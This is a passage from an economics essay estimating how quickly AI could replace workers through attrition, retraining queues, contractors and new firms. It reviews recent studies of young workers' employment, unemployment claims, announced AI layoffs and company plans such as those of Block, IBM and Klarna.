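of them finish in a year, where ρ is the rate at which people finish when there is no congestion. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year from records of a federal training program, so a worker in an empty system needs between nine and ten months. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce. If 5% of the workforce were waiting, each worker would need about 25 months.

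While displaced workers wait to retrain, some get the chance to take disability benefits or retire, and the longer the queue, the more of them accept. The speed of adoption therefore changes how many people stop working for good. When the transition takes 14.6 years, displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year, which just matches the limit on retraining. When it takes 4.4 years, the peak is 8.75%, more than three times the limit. The longer queue raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good from 8% to 26%.

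The 8% is an input, which Levy Yeyati took from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers. In that survey, 18% of those aged 55 to 67 had stopped working, compared with 4% of those under 35. The 26% is the model's result, and it depends on the retraining limit, which nobody has measured. With half as much retraining capacity, the figures would be 24% and 45%. The model also assumes that the rest of the economy can employ the people who finish retraining, which would be less likely if AI could do most jobs.

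One more dismissal at the peak of the slower transition costs society 2.51 years of average earnings, discounted to the start of the transition. The dismissed worker bears 1.22 years of that, and other workers bear the remaining 1.29 because they wait longer for jobs when she joins the queue. At average earnings of about $70,000 a year, the cost to other workers is $90,000, almost twice the cost of firing the clerk at $8,000 a month. The employer pays none of that $90,000. If the employer waited five years, until the queue was shorter, the cost to other workers would fall to 0.46 years of earnings, or about $32,000.

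Some dismissals that are profitable for a firm today would therefore be better for society if they came later. In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, Levy Yeyati went further and concluded that the market adopts AI faster than is socially best, and that stronger institutions raise the best speed. In the November version, fast adoption can be worthwhile overall. Shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years would be worthwhile if AI eventually raised labor productivity by at least 7.2% from its starting level, or 12% if time outside work has no value. The outside estimates that Levy Yeyati uses for comparison range from 1.4% to 9.4%.

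The size of the loss depends most directly on how many people can retrain at once. Doubling retraining capacity would cut the cost each dismissal at the peak imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. The federal program that the completion rates come from trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year. At the peak of the faster transition, about 14 million Americans a year would need a route back to work, though this program is only one of many.

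## Routes for AI that need no vacancy

Even if no firm dismissed anyone to make room for AI, it could still affect a firm without any job there falling vacant. In the firm of 100, staff could use AI in their existing jobs, and the firm could run AI workers beside them. The firm could also contract out some of its work to a company that uses AI, or lose customers to a new company that employs hardly anyone.

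### People who use AI in their own jobs

A bookkeeper can start using AI today, even if her job may not become vacant for another decade. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate that 33.3% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Their next survey put the share at 40.5% in August, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The share also dipped in late 2024 before rising again, so one low reading may mean little.

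The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the results, shows that the share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Firms have predicted their own use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it by late June.

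Changes in the U.S. Census Bureau's question about AI use make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It then asked about any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order.

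The table sets these figures beside the August results of Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of employees.

| Measure, United States | Share | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | August |
| Employees who use it a few times a week or more | 32% | August |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | August |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August |
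| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% | To November 1 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees that did so | 40.7% | Six-survey average to October 4 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 5.3% | August |
| Work hours saved by using it | 2.1% | August |

The last row is the most useful for judging replacement. If American employers turned all the time saved into lower employment, they could do it by not replacing the people who leave in about one month of ordinary attrition, even though ChatGPT has been on the market for four years. Even a cut that small would be hard to arrange, because 2.1% of a 40-hour week is 50 minutes per worker. In the firm of 100, the saved time adds up to two full-time jobs, but it is spread across people, such as a receptionist and a bookkeeper, who cannot all cover for one another.

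AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the people who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeds 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job.

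Employers report few effects on jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Employment had increased at 2.3% of them, decreased at 2.0%, and not changed at 95.7% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). These percentages probably describe only firms that use AI, because when the bureau first asked, two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change although only about 5% of all firms used AI. If they do, AI reduced employment at roughly 0.4% of American firms in those six months. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found similar results among nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Though 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

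What a firm does with AI seems to matter more for job cuts than how many of its workers use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report job cuts. With those two factors held constant, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report cuts. These are correlations, and a firm that already planned to cut staff might invest more in AI. Still, the findings are evidence against reading the 40.5% as an early count of jobs replaced.

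If AI became much better, tool use could still reduce employment without any dismissals. Suppose AI came to do half of everyone's work at the firm of 100, and the firm had no use for more output. AI would do half the work immediately, but the payroll would fall to 50 only as people left. At the average attrition rate that would take 32 months, though it would probably take longer. Turnover would still limit how fast jobs disappeared, but the firm would no longer have to wait for any particular post to open. It could give the bookkeeping to AI and move the bookkeeper to the front desk when that job next fell vacant, if she accepted it.

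How fast workers take up AI in their current jobs depends on how they learn to use it and how much of its work they have to check. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees and found that growth in AI use since 2024 came mostly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. Employees who saw a clear AI strategy at their organization were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Supervision sets a harder limit. If checking AI's work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can oversee the work of at most ten.

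### AI workers beside the existing staff

The firm could also keep all 100 people and run 100 AI workers alongside them. AI would then do about half the firm's work, even though nobody had left. Turnover doesn't limit how many AI workers the firm can run.

Some firms already use AI for work that nobody did before. Tabarrok reports that among firms using AI in the Census survey, 11% said it had introduced a new task, 10% said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 44% said it had supplemented or improved an employee's work.

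Whether extra workers are worth having depends on demand. An insurer cannot process more claims than its customers make, while a software company may have a backlog of features to build. Suppose a firm doubles its output and has to cut its price to sell it all. If customers buy 2% more for every 1% off the price, the price must fall by 29%, and revenue rises by 41%. If they buy only 0.5% more, the price must fall by 75%, and revenue halves. In the second case, the firm would do better to produce the same amount with fewer people, which would require departures or dismissals. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predict that over the next three years AI will raise output at their firms by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. At the American rate of attrition, ten days of departures would be enough for that cut.

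Computing power sets another limit. At $2,000 a month, the price assumed earlier for an AI clerk, 100 million AI workers would cost employers $2.4 trillion a year, and suppliers would first have to build the data centers and power stations to run them. If computing capacity for AI workers doubled every year, their number would take six to seven years to grow from one million to 100 million. A shortage of computing power would also slow replacement at vacancies, because employers would bid up the price of AI until it was no longer cheaper than a person in the less valuable jobs.

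Steven Byrnes's comparison of AGI with skilled immigrants fits this route better than it fits hiring-only adoption. If 100 million skilled immigrants arrived in the United States in one year, they would join roughly 158 million people now on payrolls. Most of the arrivals would need newly created jobs, and at first everyone would have to share the existing offices, machines and power supply. In a textbook model where two thirds of income goes to labor, the 63% increase in workers would raise output by 39% and reduce the value of what one more worker adds by 15%. Firms could employ everybody, but at lower pay until investment caught up, so existing workers could be worse off even if they all kept their jobs.

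Unlike immigrants, AI workers would need chips and electricity but no houses, schools or visas, and the income from the first million could pay for the next million far sooner than immigrants could raise a second generation. But immigrants spend most of what they earn, which gives other firms customers. The income from an AI worker would go to the AI's owners, to the firm that uses it, or to customers through lower prices. How much new demand it creates would depend on what they do with the money.

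### Work that moves to a contractor

Suppose a bank's contractor employs 300 agents to answer calls from the bank's customers. When the contract ends, the bank switches to a supplier whose AI answers most of the calls. The bank has dismissed no one and no job there has opened, but the old contractor has no calls left for its 300 agents.

The bank pays no severance and loses none of its own staff's goodwill. The old contractor does face the cost of dismissal, but it saves the whole wage of an agent who has no work left, so in the United States dismissing her would almost always save it money.

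When call center work is contracted out, how fast AI could replace agents depends on when contracts end rather than when agents leave. If contracts run for three years and end at evenly spread dates, half would come up for renewal within 18 months and all of them within 36. Turnover might be slightly faster at first. At the separation rate of professional and business services, the sector that includes contract call centers, half of the jobs would open in 15 months. Both routes would reach about two thirds of the jobs after two years. Turnover would take 50 months in total to open 90% of them, because some agents stay for years, while the last contract would have ended by month 36.

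The figures on AI and employment would largely miss such a loss. The layoffs would count toward professional and business services, although a bank made the decision. If the Census Bureau asked all three companies about their own use of AI, the bank could truthfully report no effect on its employment, the old contractor might not use AI at all, and the new one might report that AI had increased its staff, because it had hired engineers. If the 300 agents had worked in Manila, the American data would never have included their jobs. The low share of firms reporting job cuts is therefore better evidence about the staff of firms that adopt AI than about everyone whose work AI replaces.

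Outsourcing avoids the turnover limit only for work that is new or already done outside the firm. If the bank had its own call center, sending the calls to a contractor would leave its agents idle, and it would have to dismiss them or wait for them to leave. It could send the contractor only the calls that departing agents used to answer, but that would still be hiring-only adoption.

Call centers suit this route unusually well because clients can count calls, listen to recordings and write the standard they want into a contract. Other work is harder to hand over. The St. Louis Fed column reports that medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with a predicted 61%, and that occupations built around sensitive records generally adopt less than predicted. Privacy rules would restrict a contractor at least as much as the client. In Britain, when a client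 changes contractors, the staff assigned to that service normally transfer to the new one on their existing terms. An AI supplier could therefore inherit the agents it meant to replace, unless it could show that the activity had fundamentally changed.

### New firms that start with few people

A company founded after AI can do the work has no existing staff to replace. It can open with five people where an older rival has 100, undercut the rival's prices and take its customers. Jobs disappear at the older firm when it shrinks or closes.

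American retailing went through something like this in the 1990s. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, followed individual stores and found that virtually all of the sector's growth in labor productivity came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. The productivity gap between the new stores of large national chains and the single-store businesses that closed mattered most. Much of the change therefore came from established companies opening new sites, and an insurer could do the same by starting an AI-run subsidiary while its old offices kept their staff.

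New businesses are numerous but small. Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, report that more than 476,000 American firms, or 8.9%, were new in 2021, the highest share since the Great Recession. The Census Bureau (2026) expects the business applications filed in June 2026 to produce 29,741 new employers within a year. But the Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* shows that the rate at which workplaces open has declined since 1978, while the rate at which they close has held level. Artz notes in *Churning in Rural and Urban Retail Markets* that retail seems to have been one of the first sectors where the entry and exit of firms slowed, so evidence from the 1990s may overstate what new firms could do there now.

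The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 323,000 new workplaces in the first quarter of 2026, with 949,000 jobs. In the second quarter of 2025, the latest with data on permanent closures, 310,000 workplaces closed, eliminating 923,000 jobs. Each of these job totals is about 0.7% of private employment. If AI took over work only when an AI-run workplace replaced one that closed, and every job was equally likely to be in a workplace that closed, AI would need 25 years to reach half of private-sector jobs and more than 80 to reach 90%. Large, old workplaces close less often than small, new ones, so these times are probably too short.

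That estimate leaves out older firms that lose customers but survive. Counting every job lost at shrinking or closing workplaces raises the quarterly rate to 5.5%, which would cut the time to half to about three years. But this count includes jobs that shops cut after Christmas and fill again in spring, and many jobs that move between firms for reasons unrelated to technology. The 5.5% rate is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

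A more direct way to estimate the time is to track market share. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of the older firms grows by 50% a year. They reach half the market after about 11 years. If the ratio doubles every year, they take between six and seven years, and if it grows by 25% a year, almost 21. About a decade seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary market, and much less time where customers can switch suppliers online in a minute.

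Turnover matters again at the older firms, which have to lose staff as they lose sales. If they hired nobody, they could shrink by about 23% a year through ordinary attrition. That would be enough to avoid layoffs until the newcomers held about 65% of the market on the path with 50% growth, or about 38% on the path with yearly doubling. But the older firms would probably respond before then, and each one that adopted AI would take customers back from the newcomers.

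AI might speed up the entry of new firms by making it cheaper to start a company. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more than older ones, but not that they grow faster because of it. Having a small staff does little to remove the other obstacles to entry. A new insurer needs a license and enough capital to pay claims, a new hospital needs buildings, and business customers may want a supplier with a track record. Startups also cannot compete with a government tax office.

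## What employers have done with AI so far

Most American studies of the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 find the clearest change among young workers in jobs that AI can help with. They find that employers hired fewer of these workers but did not dismiss more. That looks like hiring-only adoption on a small scale. Whether AI is the reason is less certain, because hiring was slowing anyway.

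### Young workers on the payroll

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could help people finish in half the time. An occupation can be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI.

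Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

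The gap came from hiring. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age. Young people's separation rate fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, but their hiring rates in the two groups diverged.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in other occupations by about 0.5% a month. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so its growth has not sped up over the past year, although AI models have improved a great deal. At that pace, these workers' employment in exposed occupations would take about 12 years to halve relative to other occupations. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so the shortfall comes to about 1% of the sample's employment.

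How people use AI also seems to matter. Records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude show which occupations use it mainly to automate tasks and which use it mainly for help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned toward automation. The effect shrank steadily with age. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations that used Claude more for help.

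Differences in education between occupations are the main weakness in the case that AI caused the gap. In an analysis of firms present since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so this adjustment may remove the effect of another cause or part of AI's own effect. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces the difference to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

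The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that improving the data made the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring more sensitive to the choice of method. They say the patterns they found do not establish a cause.

### Firms that set out to adopt AI

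*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines what individual firms did, rather than their exposure to AI. Among about 281,000 American firms, it identifies 10,433 that had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into their work. These were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs. The paper uses LinkedIn résumés to track how many junior and senior people each firm employed from 2015 to 2025.

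Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was down about 9% relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing as before. The adopters hired far fewer juniors, and the drop in hiring was much larger than the drop in juniors leaving.

A fall of 9% in six quarters is again about 0.5% a month. If junior jobs at these firms open at the average attrition rate of 2.2% a month, the adopters left roughly a quarter more of their junior vacancies unfilled than other firms did. This is the closest thing yet to a measurement of φ, the AI share of vacancies, but it is probably too high, because juniors leave more often than average and some of their work will have gone to senior colleagues or stopped. If the other firms gave no junior vacancies to AI, the average share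 across all the firms would be about 4%.

Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, even though language models could then do very little of a junior employee's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for posts they expected to automate soon, because that was cheaper than dismissing people later. They cannot test this with their data. If they are right, firing costs can reduce employment before the technology is ready, and a firm whose junior staff has already shrunk will need fewer people to leave once it is.

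The decline in junior employment at these firms may have had another cause, since by 2023 interest rates had risen sharply and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. The decline remained when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter and allowed for trends in each industry. They also tracked employment from the date of each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A shock that hit every firm at once would not easily produce this pattern, but a firm might advertise for an AI specialist because it was already planning to reorganize.

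### Job seekers and unemployment claims

Lower hiring should make it harder for people to find work, while more dismissals should raise the number who lose it. Ahn and Carollo (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measured both in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, using the monthly survey of American households up to May 2026. They grouped workers by the share of tasks in their occupation that AI could speed up, and by how often employers in their industry asked for AI skills in job advertisements.

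Unemployment among workers with at least three quarters of their tasks exposed to AI rose by 1.4 percentage points after the end of 2022. It rose by 0.6 points among those with between half and three quarters exposed, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The main reason was that unemployed people from the most exposed occupations became less likely to find a job. The rate at which workers became unemployed rose only slightly more in those occupations than in others.

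A slowdown in hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. On average since 2012, 0.7% of workers in jobs with high AI exposure and high AI adoption became unemployed each month, and 22.9% of the unemployed found work. If both rates hold steady, unemployment settles at 0.7/(0.7 + 22.9), or 3.0%. For it to reach 4.0% without extra layoffs, the job-finding rate would have to fall to about 17%.

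Ahn and Carollo also found that people in the occupations most exposed to AI changed employers less often, and that their rate of changing employers kept falling after the rate in other occupations began to recover in late 2025. Shorter vacancy chains would have this effect, although there is no sign of them in the rate for all workers. But since about 2025, workers in the exposed occupations have been more likely to report that their duties changed while they stayed with the same employer. Firms seem to have been reorganizing the work of their existing employees, which doesn't require a vacancy.

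The most exposed group is only 4% of the labor force, and many of its members are software developers, whose job market was also weak for other reasons. In the first half of 2026, job finding recovered somewhat among highly exposed workers in industries with high AI adoption. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that persists outside booms and slumps, by about 0.2 percentage points, but they stress that this estimate is very uncertain.

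Unemployment insurance claims are more direct evidence of dismissals, because people generally qualify only if they lost a job through no fault of their own. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched the occupations on claim forms to scores for exposure to AI. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. The most exposed quarter of occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019.

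Unemployment claims did rise after 2022 and stay high among college graduates from occupations highly exposed to AI, among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in the information and professional services industries. This is the best evidence so far of dismissals in exposed jobs. But it comes from the places where technology companies had hired most heavily during the pandemic, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the cutbacks that followed. Claims data also miss the people who would be hurt most if employers used AI only to cut hiring, such as graduates who never get a first job and so have no earnings record to claim on.

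### Short jobs and earlier slumps

The finding that employers cut hiring rather than jobs depends partly on how one counts hires. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in March and since revised, Meng and Chen (2026) used federal statistics built from employers' records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. By the end of 2025, young people's employment in the exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups.

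If a call center hires ten people in a quarter and four of them leave before it ends, one method counts ten hires and four separations. Another excludes anyone who came and went within the quarter, so it counts six hires and no separations. Both give a net gain of six. The table applies the two methods to the relative decline in young workers' employment. Its figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size, and exclude small adjustments such as workers aging out of the group.

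| What counts as a hire or separation | Contribution of hiring | Contribution of separations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every start and every departure | −4.6 | −19.1 | −23.7 |
| Hires still there at the end of the quarter, and departures of people there at its start | −14.8 | −8.9 | −23.7 |

Reduced hiring accounts for over three fifths of the decline by the method that ignores very short jobs, and about a fifth by the other. The first method is probably more useful for judging how fast AI could replace workers, because someone who stays three weeks barely changes how many jobs are filled. It supports the view that the decline came mostly from reduced hiring, but separations still account for more than a third. Separations include quits as well as layoffs, so even that share may not reflect dismissals.

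Meng and Chen's comparison with earlier slumps is a greater problem for the claim that AI is responsible. The table shows how employment in the industries now most exposed to AI changed over two earlier recessions and their aftermaths, and over the recent period.

| Period | Young workers, exposed industries | Older workers, exposed industries | Young workers' relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −10% | −7% | −15% |
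| 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | −23% | −7% | −18% |
| Late 2022 to the end of 2025 | −13% | +2% | −16% |

Young people in these industries saw about as large a decline in 2001, when no employer had a language model. No recession-free period between 2004 and 2019 had a decline as large, so the recent one is unusual for a growing economy. But it is less striking when Meng and Chen compare exposed industries only with others in the same broad sector. Choosing industries at random within sectors would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

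A hiring slowdown can hurt young workers most even when employers cut hiring equally across age groups. If an insurer normally hires enough people each year to replace 40% of its youngest staff and 10% of its older staff, cutting all hiring by a quarter shrinks the young group by 10% in a year and the older group by 2.5%, assuming people keep leaving at the old rate. Meng and Chen's figures fit this explanation, because the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries held up at least as well, in percentage terms, as that of older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree, where exposed and other jobs depend on new hires to a more similar extent.

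The number of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier slumps but appears to have held steady since 2022. The measured increase of 2% is too imprecise to be strong evidence of growth. Employers could have kept the numbers steady by retaining their existing workers and leaving vacancies unfilled, whether because of AI or caution about the economy.

National household data also show different timing from the payroll records. In Meng and Chen's analysis, the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen almost not at all by June 2025, when ADP's records showed a shortfall of about 15%. A gap of about 12% appeared only between July 2025 and September 2026, and it came from growth elsewhere while the number of young workers in exposed occupations hardly changed. The gap shrank to about 2% when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state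 equal weight.

### Studies that find little or no effect

A Yale Budget Lab study cited by Hyman and colleagues found no link between AI exposure and unemployment nationwide. This is consistent with the payroll evidence, which also shows no general loss of jobs because the shortfall among workers in their early twenties is too small to show up in the total. Danish research is a stronger challenge to the payroll evidence. Using administrative records, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI, and no special decline among their early-career workers. Danish employers can dismiss people cheaply, so Denmark is one of the places where job losses should appear if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale.

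The two firm-level results may differ because they measure different kinds of adoption. A company that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than one that lets its staff use a chatbot. Some tools may even raise hiring, since Meng and Chen mention research that links the adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

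Swedish rules protect long-serving workers by generally requiring employers to dismiss the most recent hires first. ProMarket, a publication on economics and competition policy, reports that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 fell clearly at Swedish employers highly exposed to AI, while the change in separations was only about a quarter as large. Those employers did not replace all the young people who left. The rules make dismissals difficult, so the Swedish result shows how employers behave under that constraint. In the United States, where dismissal is easier, employers seem to have behaved in much the same way. So far, they have evidently seen too little gain from AI to make dismissal worth the trouble.

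Employers who do fill a vacancy may change the job first. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model read a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge how many of the listed tasks AI could do. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI fell after the middle of 2023. About 52% of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, 39% from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of jobs, and the rest from both together. When a post opened, many firms changed the job rather than giving it to AI or refilling it unchanged, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, the people hired may end up doing different work from what was advertised.

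### Announced layoffs beside ordinary turnover

News reports often give a different impression because they count announced layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known American count. According to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the figures, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

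American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, or about 19.4 million in eleven months. The cuts blamed on AI equal 0.7% of that eleven-month total, about one in 400 of all separations, and 0.09% of the jobs on American payrolls. Even if the true number of AI layoffs were ten times larger, ordinary turnover would still open about 40 times as many jobs as those layoffs removed.

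Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). That is only about 4% of the layoffs and discharges that the government's survey records, since most layoffs, such as a shop letting its Christmas staff go in January, are too small or too routine to announce. The 21% share that employers blamed on AI is therefore weak evidence about layoffs in general.

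A few large announcements can also swing the monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July, fewer than 9,000 over the next three months, and 20,992 in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that November, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio had 15,790, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, said the same month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That one multi-year plan probably accounts for most of the jump.

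### Why employers' reasons are weak evidence

Challenger's figures are based on the reasons employers give for job cuts, which Challenger does not check, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, told the magazine that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's role in job cuts. Shareholders may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient through AI than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. But blaming AI can anger staff and draw political attention, and in China employers can lose in court for it. Companies don't have to announce or explain jobs they leave unfilled, so counts of AI job cuts miss almost all cases where a company uses AI only to reduce hiring.

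Most job cuts also have several causes, and a single stated reason leaves some out. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) attributes a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions and 28% to AI. A company with weak sales and new software could honestly give either reason. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, so people lose their jobs even if AI does none of their work.

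Amazon's explanation for its job cuts changed within two days. When it announced about 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025, it described AI as a transformative technology in its message to staff. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture and, for the moment, not really about AI.

### What companies' plans imply

The size and timing of a plan are more informative than the reason for it, because they show whether a company could have waited for people to leave. The table compares five plans with the 2025 American separation rate for the nearest industry. The last column gives how long turnover at that rate would take to shrink the workforce by the same amount if the company hired nobody. These times are minimums, since separation rates include layoffs.

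| Company and staff affected | Cut | Time allowed or taken | Cut per month | Industry separation rate per month | Time turnover would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, whole company | About 40% | Nearly all at once | About 40% | 2.1% | 24 months |
| Atlassian, whole company | About 10% | Nearly all at once | About 10% | 2.8% | 4 months |
| Procter & Gamble, product supply | 20–30% | To the end of 2030 | 0.5–0.7% | 2.4% | 9–15 months |
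| IBM, back office | 30% | Five years | 0.6% | 2.8% | 13 months |
| Klarna, whole company | 38% | Two years | 2.0% | 2.1% | 23 months |

Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, openly chose dismissal. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000 because AI tools let smaller teams do more. He wrote that he had rejected cutting gradually over months or years because repeated rounds of cuts damage morale and trust. The usual calculation of firing costs leaves out this damage. If each round of layoffs frightens the people who stay, one large round does less harm than several small ones, and a company that expects to need fewer people has a reason to act early. Departing American staff got 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, so AI would have to save only about an eighth of a worker's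 cost to justify dismissal. But Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019, so it might have made large cuts without AI.

Atlassian, an Australian software company, announced in March 2026 that it would cut about 1,600 people. It could have reached the same size in about four months if it had stopped hiring. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the savings would pay for investment in AI and in sales to large companies, and that AI changed the mix of skills the company needed. Turnover doesn't help much with changing that mix, because the people who leave are not necessarily the ones whose skills the company no longer wants.

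Procter & Gamble has time to rely on departures to cut its product-supply staff. If they left at the average rate for manufacturing, the company could reach its target by the end of 2030 by leaving between a fifth and a third of vacancies unfilled. But workers at large, old manufacturers tend to stay longer than average. If Procter & Gamble's staff left at 0.82% a month, the rate for long-held jobs in the two-group model, a 30% cut would mean leaving about nine in ten vacancies unfilled, and the company would probably need buyouts or layoffs as well.

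The insurer Allstate is also pursuing an AI-based efficiency program and plans to reduce its staff, 中财网 reports. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Even if all of those cuts were at Allstate, which has about 55,000 employees, it would lose about 10% of its staff. At the industry's average turnover rate, the same share would leave in about five months.

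IBM and Klarna relied on attrition. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs such as those in human resources. He expected AI and automation to replace 30% of about 26,000 such jobs over five years. That meant cutting only 0.6% of the jobs a month. Normal departures could cover that several times over, so IBM did not have to decide whether AI justified dismissing anyone in those jobs.

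Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much faster. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in December 2024 that it had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that around 20% of its staff left every year. Its staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, or 2.0% a month. Departures of 20% a year are 1.9% a month, so the company shrank about as fast as attrition alone allows. Since the hiring freeze covered only the second of the two years, some of the fall must have had other causes, such as extra departures or the sale of part of the business.

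Both companies later started hiring again. Klarna began recruiting for customer service in 2025, after Siemiatkowski concluded that cutting costs had lowered service quality. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, with jobs it had rewritten to account for AI. A company that shrank by leaving posts empty can reverse the cuts by advertising those posts, but Block would have to replace 4,000 people who took their knowledge of the company with them.
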